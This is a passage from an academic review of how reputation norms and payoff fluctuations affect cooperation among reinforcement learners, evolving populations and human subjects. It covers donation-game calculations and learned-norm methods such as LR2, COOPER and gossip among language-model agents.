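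At intermediate values of p, the outcome can depend on the population's history. With p = 0.8, agents in a population that helps in both states have an incentive to continue, since a label earned in the poor state is worth 1.17. In a population that has stopped helping in the poor state, a label earned there brings a benefit only if the rich state comes next. It is therefore worth only 0.45, and agents have no reason to resume helping. Both patterns are stable, so a population that stops helping in the poor state may never start again, even though the payoffs would support it.

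### Higher stakes and the temptation to defect

So far only the benefit has varied. If the cost varies too, an agent may face a high cost now in return for an ordinary benefit later. Suppose b and c are both multiplied by a factor, the stakes, that varies between encounters. With baseline values b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, helping is worthwhile unless the current stakes are more than 2.25 times those expected at the next encounter. A brief threefold increase in stakes therefore makes defection worthwhile while it lasts, but a permanent tenfold increase doesn't change the agent's choice.

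Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this problem among firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, and the others respond with competitive prices from then on. With N firms, undercutting brings a one-time gain of N − 1 times the firm's share of the collusive profit. This gain rises with current demand, but the future profits lost as punishment don't depend on current demand when demand shocks are independent. Collusion at the monopoly price is therefore hardest to sustain in a boom.

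Cartel members can lower their price during a boom until undercutting is no longer worthwhile, whereas an agent in the donation game can only help or not help. The donation game is closer to a variant in the earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), where firms can choose only the monopoly price or the competitive one. In that variant, collusion breaks down completely in strong booms. This lowers the future profits that a defecting firm would lose, so collusion survives in fewer demand states than it would with flexible prices.

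Cooperation based on reputation can break down in the same way. Suppose the benefit of helping is 3.5 and the cost is either 1 or 2, with equal probability each time. If everyone always helped good partners, a good label would be worth 1.575. That justifies a cost of 1 but not 2, so agents stop helping when the cost is higher. A good label then brings help only half the time and is worth 0.79, which doesn't justify even the lower cost. Agents therefore stop helping at either cost, even though the average cost of 1.5 is below the label's original value.

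Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) found that, at a given level of demand, colluding firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising. Falling demand makes future cooperation less valuable, just as an approaching spell of low payoffs makes a good reputation label less valuable.

Reinforcement learners respond to these incentives, at least in fixed pairs without reputations. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, trained two Q-learners that sold the same product. Demand was high or low with equal odds in each period, and the learners saw the current demand and the previous period's prices. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each discount factor from 0.60 to 0.99. At discount factors of roughly 0.70–0.85, the learners most often charged less when demand was high, and they earned almost nothing in those periods. At 0.96, they most often kept a constant price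 in both demand states, which earned them 81% of the profit that a shared monopoly would earn.

To check whether threats of punishment sustained the constant price, Ye forced one learner to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount. This was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high, consistent with the theory that undercutting is more tempting when demand is high. But the theory also predicts higher prices in booms for discount factors above 0.583, and pairs with discount factors of 0.70–0.85 usually charged less in booms. Learners may therefore need more patience than a stability calculation suggests.

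Methods that encourage cooperation with a fixed bonus also work less well when the scale of payoffs changes. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested learners that can reward or penalise each other, again without reputations. The experiments rescaled or shifted everyone's rewards during training while keeping the game a social dilemma. MATE, an existing method that uses tokens with a fixed value of 1, performed well with stable rewards but lost much of its cooperation in all but one of the tests with changing rewards. The team's own method, DRIVE, sets incentives from differences between the agents' rewards, so the incentives scale with the payoffs. It mostly maintained cooperation, but it relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

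The same weakness should affect models that add reputation directly to the reward. In Wu's experiment, for example, if all payoffs tripled, an agent would give up 3 by cooperating, more than the largest possible bonus of 2. Reputation that works through partners' behaviour avoids this problem when the change lasts, because the help an agent gets from having a good label grows along with what it gives up.

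### Reputations after a poor spell

When poor spells are long enough that everyone stops helping, the labels can become a second obstacle to cooperation. Suppose the norm treats a refusal during a poor spell like any other. Under image scoring and shunning, everyone has a bad label after one encounter. Under stern judging and simple standing, about half the population will have good labels at any time during a long poor spell.

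Now suppose that good times return, the agents discriminate again, and everyone happens to have a bad label. The next table shows the share of good labels after a number of rounds, in each of which every agent acts once:

| Norm | All labels visible, after 1 round | Half of labels visible, after 3 rounds | All visible, 1% of labels wrong, after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0% | 87.5% | 17% |
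| Shunning | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Stern judging | 100% | 87.5% | 99% |
| Simple standing | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With visible labels and no errors, discriminators who are all labelled bad keep refusing each other under image scoring and shunning, because refusing a bad partner also earns a bad label. Under stern judging and simple standing, these refusals count as justified, so all labels are good after one round and cooperation resumes in the next.

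Under image scoring, missing information can free a population from the trap, just as it ends the chains of refusals that exploration causes. With q = 0.5, the share of bad labels halves every round. Under stern judging, poor information slows recovery, because an agent that unknowingly helps a bad partner gets a bad label. Under shunning, missing information doesn't help, because any action toward a bad partner earns a bad label.

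Labelling errors also prevent a permanent trap. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, a few refusals earn good labels by mistake, and discriminators help those agents. Under both image scoring and shunning, the share of good labels after t rounds is

½ [1 − (1 − 2μ)^t].

The share of good labels never exceeds one half, because errors also turn good labels into bad ones. It also rises slowly, so the next drought will often arrive before cooperation has recovered. With p = 0.95, a rich spell lasts 20 encounters on average, and after 20 rounds only 17% of labels are good when μ is 1%. At the 0.1% error rate in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, only 2% are good.

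Under image scoring, exploration speeds this up if agents are allowed to help bad partners. With an exploration rate of 0.1, 5% of moves toward bad partners are random acts of help, and the share of good labels reaches 44% after 20 rounds. But being allowed to help bad partners also gives learners a reason to help everyone, so they wouldn't remain discriminators.

A norm could avoid the problem by taking the payoff state into account, for example by leaving reputations unchanged while payoffs are poor. Agents would then have the same reputations when payoffs improved as they had before the decline. But observers would have to know the payoff state and agree on it, which may be difficult when conditions differ from place to place.

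### Visible and hidden payoff states

An agent can adjust to the payoff state only if it observes that state. At p = 0.95, a learner that observes a poor state should stop helping, because a good label is worth only 0.97 in that state. A learner that can't observe the state averages over rich and poor periods when it estimates the value of helping a good partner. In the long run, half of all encounters are rich at any p, so this learner values a good label at 1.575 and keeps helping. If no agent observes the state, cooperation continues through poor periods and the labels never collapse.

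Hiding the cost can also sustain cooperation. In the example with costs of 1 and 2, cooperation collapses when agents know the current cost. Agents that learn the cost only after acting help every time, because the label's value of 1.575 exceeds the average cost of 1.5.

The averaging works only if agents learn slowly compared with changes in the state. For example, a discriminator with a good label in a population of discriminators earns 4 per encounter in rich times, 1 in poor times and 2.5 on average. Suppose it updates after every encounter and its estimates have settled at their long-run values, where helping is worth 0.575 more than refusing. When a poor spell begins, its estimate for helping falls because it helps almost every time, while its estimate for refusing barely changes because it rarely refuses.

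With a learning rate of 0.1, each poor encounter lowers the estimate for helping by about 0.15, so refusing ranks above helping after four encounters. With a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 40. Poor spells last 20 encounters on average at p = 0.95, and only about one in seven lasts for 40, so an agent will usually stop helping during a poor spell at the higher learning rate but not at the lower one. Larger batches should also help sustain cooperation. A batch of 64 encounters covers about three spells and, at an exploration rate of 0.1, includes about three refusals, so the estimates for helping and refusing both reflect a mixture of conditions.

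If only one fast learner stopped helping, it would soon start again, because refusing also earns less in poor times and the learner would lower its estimate of what refusing earns. But a drought affects everyone, so many agents would stop helping at the same time, and cooperation might not return when the drought ends. Ordinary sampling noise is less dangerous because different agents have bad luck at different times.

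The evolutionary models of Kleshnina and colleagues don't test this mechanism, because the next state depends on the players' behaviour. Information helped cooperation in some of their games and harmed it in others, and two games, both played repeatedly by the same pair, show how much a small detail can affect the result. In one, any defection in the better state leads to one round in a worse state, after which the better state returns automatically. The benefit of cooperation was 1.8 in the better state and 1.3 in the worse one, and the cost was 1 in both. Informed players learned to cooperate, while uninformed players mostly defected.

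Informed players can use a version of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift that responds to the state. This version is stable here because the benefits meet the condition from Hilbe and colleagues' model, 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. Uninformed players can use only the ordinary version, which needs a higher benefit of more than 2.

The result reversed when the game was changed slightly so that the better state returned only if at least one player cooperated. Uninformed players then cooperated more than informed ones. The ordinary version of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was stable, but informed players drifted toward similar strategies that occasionally let defectors invade. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 two-state games in which the current state and the players' actions fully determine the next state. Information made no difference in 21 of them and increased cooperation in most of the others. Uninformed players cooperated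 considerably more in only two games.

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) calculated how two Q-learners behave when each round is either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, chosen at random with equal odds. Their model has no reputations and leaves out sampling noise. Learners that always recognised the game defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Small observation errors lowered their average payoff. Above a critical error rate, cooperation in both games became stable, because a learner that can't tell the games apart has to treat them alike.

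That advantage disappeared when only one learner was poorly informed. The poorly informed learner learned to cooperate in both games, while the well-informed one defected in every prisoner's dilemma and earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation. Unequal information also undermined cooperation in Ye's pricing model. When only one learner saw demand, its price cuts during booms looked like cheating to the other, and the resulting price wars left prices low in both demand states.

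Reputation would limit this kind of exploitation in the donation game. Suppose one informed agent joins a population that can't see the state and always helps good partners. At p = 0.95, it gains by refusing to help in poor times, but only 0.03 per refusal because uninformed partners respond to its bad label. If poor spells were shorter than 13.5 encounters on average, it would gain nothing.

### Evidence from evolving populations and from people

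Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, found that large fluctuations in payoffs can make a prisoner's dilemma behave like a Hawk-Dove game, in which two strategies coexist because each does better when it is rare. They studied evolving populations with no learning algorithms or reputations, in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs.

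In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, and mutual defection gives each an average of 2. A defector gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets 1. Every agent also has a background payoff of 10. Only the payoff from mutual defection fluctuates, rising above its average in one generation and falling below it by the same amount in the next. If that amount is 5, each agent in a population of defectors receives a total of 17 in one generation and 7 in the next, while a rare cooperator receives 11 in both.

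Defectors have a higher average payoff, at 12, but growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and 17 × 7 = 119 is less than 11 × 11 = 121. So the cooperators' share grows by about 1.7% every two generations. With these payoffs, cooperators can invade if the fluctuation exceeds about 4.8. They can't take over completely, because in a population of cooperators a defector earns 14 and a cooperator earns 13.

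Q-learners probably wouldn't benefit from this effect, because they estimate ordinary averages, and defecting against a defector still pays 1 more on average than cooperating. The example also depends on generations in which mutual defection pays −3, less than the 1 that a cooperator gets from a defector. In those generations the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game without reputations, cooperators earn c less than defectors in every state, so fluctuations in b alone can't sustain cooperation even when strategies spread by reproduction.

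*Stochasticity in economic losses increases the value of reputation in indirect reciprocity* (Dos Santos, Placì and Wedekind, 2015) reports an experiment on reputation with 144 students in 16 groups of nine. In each encounter, one player was about to lose money, and another could pay 1 Swiss franc to reduce the loss to 1 franc. In half the groups, the initial loss was always 4 francs. In the others, it was 3 or 5 francs, equally often and in random order. Everyone saw the full history of the player in need, and each player took each role 24 times. The same two players never met with their roles reversed, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

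Variable losses didn't make people more helpful overall. They helped in 76.3% of encounters with stable losses and 70.1% with variable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). But generosity was more profitable when losses varied. With variable losses, players who always helped would finish with an estimated 12 francs more than players who never helped (p = 0.044). With stable losses, they would finish with about 6 francs less, though this estimate was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is borderline (p = 0.06 in the main analysis and 0.028 in a second one).

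In donation-game terms, the cost c was 1 and the benefit b was either always 3 or randomly 2 or 4. The average benefit was the same, so the condition for independent draws predicts no difference in the value of a good label. But people seem to have responded to reputations differently when losses varied. Dos Santos and colleagues found signs that selfish players then received less help, and they suggest that unpredictable losses may cause stress and make people less forgiving. People also helped more often when the loss was 5 francs (73.5%) than when it was 3 (66.7%), although the current benefit shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about their own payoff.

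The participants were people, and a Q-learner has no comparable reaction to unpredictability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reputation can keep working when payoffs vary by chance, but not that this variation would strengthen reputation among artificial agents.

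## Whether agents can learn the norm as well as the behaviour

Most of the learners that cooperated in earlier sections were given their norm. One judge labelled every action, and everyone saw the same labels. Without that judge, agents have to form their own opinions of each other and learn a rule for doing so. All the work in this section keeps payoffs fixed.

### When opinions differ

Suppose every agent applies stern judging privately, and one observer mistakenly decides that agent B is bad. Agent C, who also thinks B is bad, then refuses to help B. The mistaken observer approves, but everyone who still thinks well of B now considers C bad. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements multiply, because observers who disagree about an agent interpret its later encounters differently. According to *Quantitative assessment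 can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, the leading eight norms are vulnerable to this problem, and populations can split into groups that rarely help each other.

Morsky and colleagues' equations for shared and private reputations show how much damage disagreement does. The next table applies them to a population of discriminators in which 2% of attempts to help fail and observers get 2% of labels wrong. The last column shows how much trying to help, rather than refusing, raises the chance that a random observer thinks well of the agent.

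| Norm | Good labels when shared | Good opinions when private | Effect of helping on a private observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% | +94 points |
| Shunning | 34% | 2% | +2 points |
| Stern judging | 96% | 50% | none |
| Simple standing | 96% | 83% | +78 points |

Under stern judging, private opinions end up random. Half of all observers think the partner is good and approve of helping, while the other half think the partner is bad and disapprove. Helping therefore doesn't improve an agent's reputation, and refusing saves c. In these equations, any error rate above zero eventually has this effect. Image scoring is unaffected because it ignores the partner's reputation.

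Simple standing holds up better but has another problem. The equations treat observers' opinions as independent, so an agent's own view of its partner doesn't predict what others think of that partner. Helping improves the agent's reputation by 78 points whether or not the agent considers the partner good. If that gain outweighs the cost of helping, the agent should help everyone, which is the same conflict that makes image scoring fragile. This is close to a worst case, because observers who all watch the same encounters would agree more often.

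Evolutionary studies suggest the same. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, compared all possible moral rules under private assessment. Many were evolutionarily stable without errors, but none were stable with them. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, simulated private judgment and found that cooperation became unstable. Where it survived, discriminators could coexist with unconditional cooperators.

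Gossip can restore agreement about reputations. In Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos's model in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, agents copy each other's opinions, and disagreement shrinks exponentially with the amount of copying. If each agent copies once on average, their formulas imply that the share of good opinions under stern judging recovers to about 90% at the same 2% error rates. An agent then gains 87 points of reputation by helping a partner it considers good and loses 32 by helping one it considers bad, so it again has a reason to discriminate between them. A moderate amount of honest gossip may therefore make a central judge unnecessary.

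Learning is also harder when agents judge each other privately. Simple Q-learners need to see their own label to connect an action with its later reward, but no such label exists when each future partner has a separate opinion of them.

### Why good norms drift away

Even if everyone shares the same labels, agents may have no reason to judge well. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) studied an evolving population in which each agent has a strategy and a norm. After an encounter, each agent uses its own norm to report on its partner, and the whole community adopts the resulting label. The four strategies and 16 norms form 64 combinations, which spread by imitation.

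At b/c = 5, cooperation reached at most 7% of the level under the best imposed norm, and about 3% in populations of more than 50. Agents that always defect made up over 80% of the population in the long run.

This happens because an agent's norm has almost no effect on its own payoff. A population of discriminators that use stern judging can resist defectors. But an agent that behaves the same way while judging by a worse norm earns practically as much, so the worse norm can spread by chance. Once it is common, labels no longer protect the population, and defectors take over. Xu and colleagues compare a reputation system to a public good that nobody has an incentive to maintain.

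Limiting the choice of norms helps agents cooperate. When agents could choose only between stern judging and simple standing, cooperation reached 85% of the best level. Adding shunning as a third option reduced this to 46%. A choice between stern judging and image scoring gave 36%, so even two norms that are reasonable on their own can work badly together.

### Learners that judge each other

Anastassacos and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with Q-learners. A randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and labelled both participants. It had to learn a verdict for each of the four combinations of an agent's action and its partner's reputation, and it received no reward for judging. As in the team's other experiments on remedies, b/c was 5.

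| Support for the learners | Result |
|---|---|
| None | general defection |
| Half the population are fixed discriminators | 30% cooperation among learners |
| Half are fixed discriminators, and learners receive introspective rewards | 80% cooperation |

Without support, the agents quickly learned to defect against everyone. Labels then did not affect how anyone was treated, so the agents had nothing from which to learn a useful norm. Seeding the population with fixed discriminators achieved little even at 50%, although 20% had been enough when stern judging was imposed. Introspective rewards alone worked better than seeding alone, but the agents' strategies remained uncoordinated.

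With both kinds of support, the agents settled on image scoring and the discriminator strategy about 75% of the time. This is surprising, because learners who are free to help bad partners shouldn't remain discriminators under image scoring. The introspective reward may explain it. Each agent imagines meeting a copy of itself, so an agent with a good label receives this reward for helping partners labelled good but not for helping those labelled bad. This can give the agent a reason to discriminate that doesn't come from reputation.

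It is less clear how the agents came to agree on image scoring. In one-step Q-learning, a label can affect the judge's next observation only if the judge's next partner is one of the two agents it has just labelled. In a population of ten, this happens about two times in nine. The fixed discriminators probably helped because they acted on the labels, but a norm that agents learn only when half the population has a fixed strategy is at best partly learned.

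### Ratings that change the reward

LR2 scales an agent's rewards by its reputation, which gives learners a more direct incentive to take account of each other's assessments. Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four permanent neighbours, so the model combines learning and reputation but does not include changing partners.

Each agent learns two policies. One chooses whether to cooperate, and the other rates each neighbour. Training alternates between the two:

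1. Agents adjust their behaviour using the scaled rewards.
2. They play again with the new behaviour.
3. They adjust their ratings according to how the neighbours' changed behaviour affected their own payoffs.

The signal for ratings compares the payoff from each neighbour with the average across all four. The published formula adds up these differences, but differences from an average always sum to zero, so the method can only work if it uses each neighbour's difference separately.

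Agents also incur a penalty when they rate a neighbour differently from how others rate it. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a small weight of 0.2, and in the hardest game tested it was lowest when agreement had as much weight as payoffs. Some pressure to agree seems useful, but agents can also agree on bad ratings.

Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with two simpler versions. Their payoffs correspond to donation games with the following ratios:

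| What agents use | Cooperation at b/c = 11 | Cooperation at b/c = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions, without reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Learned reputations as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Learned reputations that also scale rewards (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

The middle row is the most relevant. At b/c = 11, agents learned to rate and to cooperate without any change to their rewards. Direct reciprocity between permanent neighbours may have contributed, although agents that saw only past actions never cooperated. At b/c = 4.3, reputation as information was no longer enough.

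The reward scaling alone can remove the dilemma. In one set of runs, mutual cooperation paid 1 and defecting against a cooperator paid 1.37. Cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75, and defectors stayed below 0.1. If the unscaled payoff and reputation each have a weight of one half, cooperation is worth 0.875 after scaling and defection at most 0.75. Cooperating is then better even if neighbours treat cooperators and defectors alike.

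The scaling makes a high rating valuable from the start, so agents only have to learn whom to rate highly. They learned to give cooperators higher ratings, much as image scoring does.

Song and colleagues point out that the scaling in this design also magnifies losses, so an agent with a high reputation loses more when it helps a partner that defects. A payoff of −0.33 counts as −0.33 at a reputation of 1, but only about −0.17 at a reputation of 0. Early in training, when help often goes unreturned, this discourages the agents with the best reputations from helping.

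### Learning opinions from game rewards

Song and colleagues designed COOPER to avoid rewarding reputation directly. Each agent privately scores every other agent between −1 and 1. It shares these scores with its neighbours in a fixed social network, but plays against randomly drawn partners. COOPER therefore combines learning, reputation and changing partners. Each agent has three parts:

- **A gossip module** combines the agent's own scores with those of its neighbours.
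- **A policy** chooses an action, using the partner's score and an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
- **An interaction module** updates the partner's score from their last two encounters.

During play, the modules run in that order, but in training the interaction module comes before the policy. The program first updates the partner's score using the encounter that has just ended, then evaluates how well the policy would have chosen with that score. Errors in the policy's choices pass back through both modules, so game rewards train the scores as well as the actions. This gives agents an incentive to form opinions that help them predict their partners, but not ones that benefit everyone else.

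The training objective can include a consensus term, which penalises an agent when its scores differ from its neighbours' average. Whether this term supplies part of the norm depends on the experiment. When all agents learn together from scratch, Song and colleagues set its weight to zero, so any agreement comes from the game and from gossip. When one COOPER agent joins agents with an existing norm, the weight is 0.5. The neighbours' scores already reflect that norm, so the term trains the newcomer to copy them. The newcomer tests therefore show that COOPER can adapt to a norm, but not that it would discover the norm from rewards alone.

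In the first such test, one COOPER agent joined nine partners that used a reputation-based version of Tit-for-Tat, and it quickly learned to cooperate. In another test, the partners defected unless the agent's score exceeded 0.5. Each act of help raised the score by 0.25, so without gossip an agent had to help a partner three times before the partner would help back. COOPER learned to do this. Its good opinion of these partners then spread through gossip, and they began to help each other too. In a mixed group, COOPER helped conditional partners often and unconditional cooperators slightly less, since unconditional cooperators would help anyway.

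Learning from scratch was harder. The main donation game used b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.67. COOPER cooperated more than the baseline methods on all three types of network tested. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections, and lowest when everyone was connected to everyone. On scale-free networks, the details made a large difference:

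| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, neutral starting scores, honest gossip | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, all scores start at 1 | 38% |
| 10 agents, all scores start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, random starting scores | 48% |
| 10 agents, gossip can be dishonest | 47% |

Song and colleagues attribute the fall in larger populations to slower gossip. But the larger populations trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones, and may have needed more.

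Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation, and removing the interaction module eliminated it. Gossip can spread opinions, but another mechanism must first tie them to behaviour.

The team also tested the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. COOPER learned some restraint, though the improvement was moderate. Song and colleagues suggest that agents need more context than the current scores provide.

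### A norm that isn't reciprocity

When all the agents were connected, they developed a norm unlike any in the theory. They tended to refuse partners they had helped last time and to help those they had refused. Song and colleagues summarise the norm in simple rules. An agent lowers its score for a partner by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners whose score is above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6.

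Two agents that start with neutral scores therefore help each other, then refuse each other, and keep alternating. They earn 0.2 in one encounter and nothing in the next, an average of 0.1, which is half of what they would earn if they always cooperated.

Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. They check a single deviation, in which an agent refuses once and then helps while its partner refuses. The agent earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for a total of 0.2, the same as following the norm. But an agent that always refuses does better. Under the published rules, the score its partner gives it depends only on the partner's own actions, so the partner keeps alternating whatever the agent does. The agent then earns 0.5 every second encounter, or 0.25 on average, which is more than twice what it would earn by following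 the norm.

The simplified rules leave out gossip, which might lead others to punish such an agent. Without gossip, this is turn-taking that anyone can exploit, and helping brings no reputational benefit. Agents at the edge of a scale-free network were more cooperative, and after mutual cooperation they refused only some of the time. COOPER's results are therefore good evidence that learners can develop shared patterns of judgment and cooperate without a reward for reputation, but much weaker evidence that they can discover a norm that makes cooperation stable.

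### A learner that chooses the norm for others

Another option is to have one learner set the norm while everyone else only responds to it. Pires and colleagues explored this in a work-in-progress paper for a 2026 workshop. Their learner observes a population of 100 agents playing the donation game but doesn't play itself. It chooses one of 16 norms and receives a reward equal to the population's rate of cooperation. The study includes reputation and changing partners, but only the norm-setter uses reinforcement learning, while the agents spread strategies by imitation.

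This removes the problem Xu and colleagues identified, because the norm-setter benefits directly when its norm works. However, the norm-setter sees a limited number of encounters before each choice and can't see the agents' strategies. If it sees an agent refuse to cooperate with a bad partner, the agent could be a discriminator or an unconditional defector, and the best norm may depend on which.

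Pires and colleagues set b/c at 10, trained the norm-setter for two million steps, and tested it from all 5,151 possible starting mixes of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and discriminators. When the norm-setter saw only one encounter at a time, it did about as well as choosing norms at random. It generally did better when it saw more encounters, up to 1,000, although the improvement wasn't steady. It could then lead more populations to cooperation, and it used norms such as stern judging more often. Populations made up mostly of unconditional cooperators and defectors still collapsed, probably because a norm has little influence when few agents look at labels.

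Even with many observations, the learned policy produced less cooperation than keeping stern judging or image scoring throughout. Training was part of the problem, because the population changes by at most one agent per step and often spends long periods with nearly all agents defecting, during which the learner forgets what worked in other states. Running several copies of the environment in parallel helped. These are early results, but for now a designer who already knows a good norm would do better to impose it.

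### Gossip among language-model agents

Language models offer a different route, because they have already learned what praise and criticism mean. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, a system in which agents play an open-ended donation game. No pair meets twice, and recipients post public messages about how donors treated them. The agents are existing models with no training on the game, prompted to pursue their own long-term payoff and given a memory of past encounters and messages. Across eight models, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% with the messages and from 0% to 36% without them. When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 was positive. Reinforcement learners that start from nothing also have to agree on what a label means, but they have no earlier training to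 draw on.
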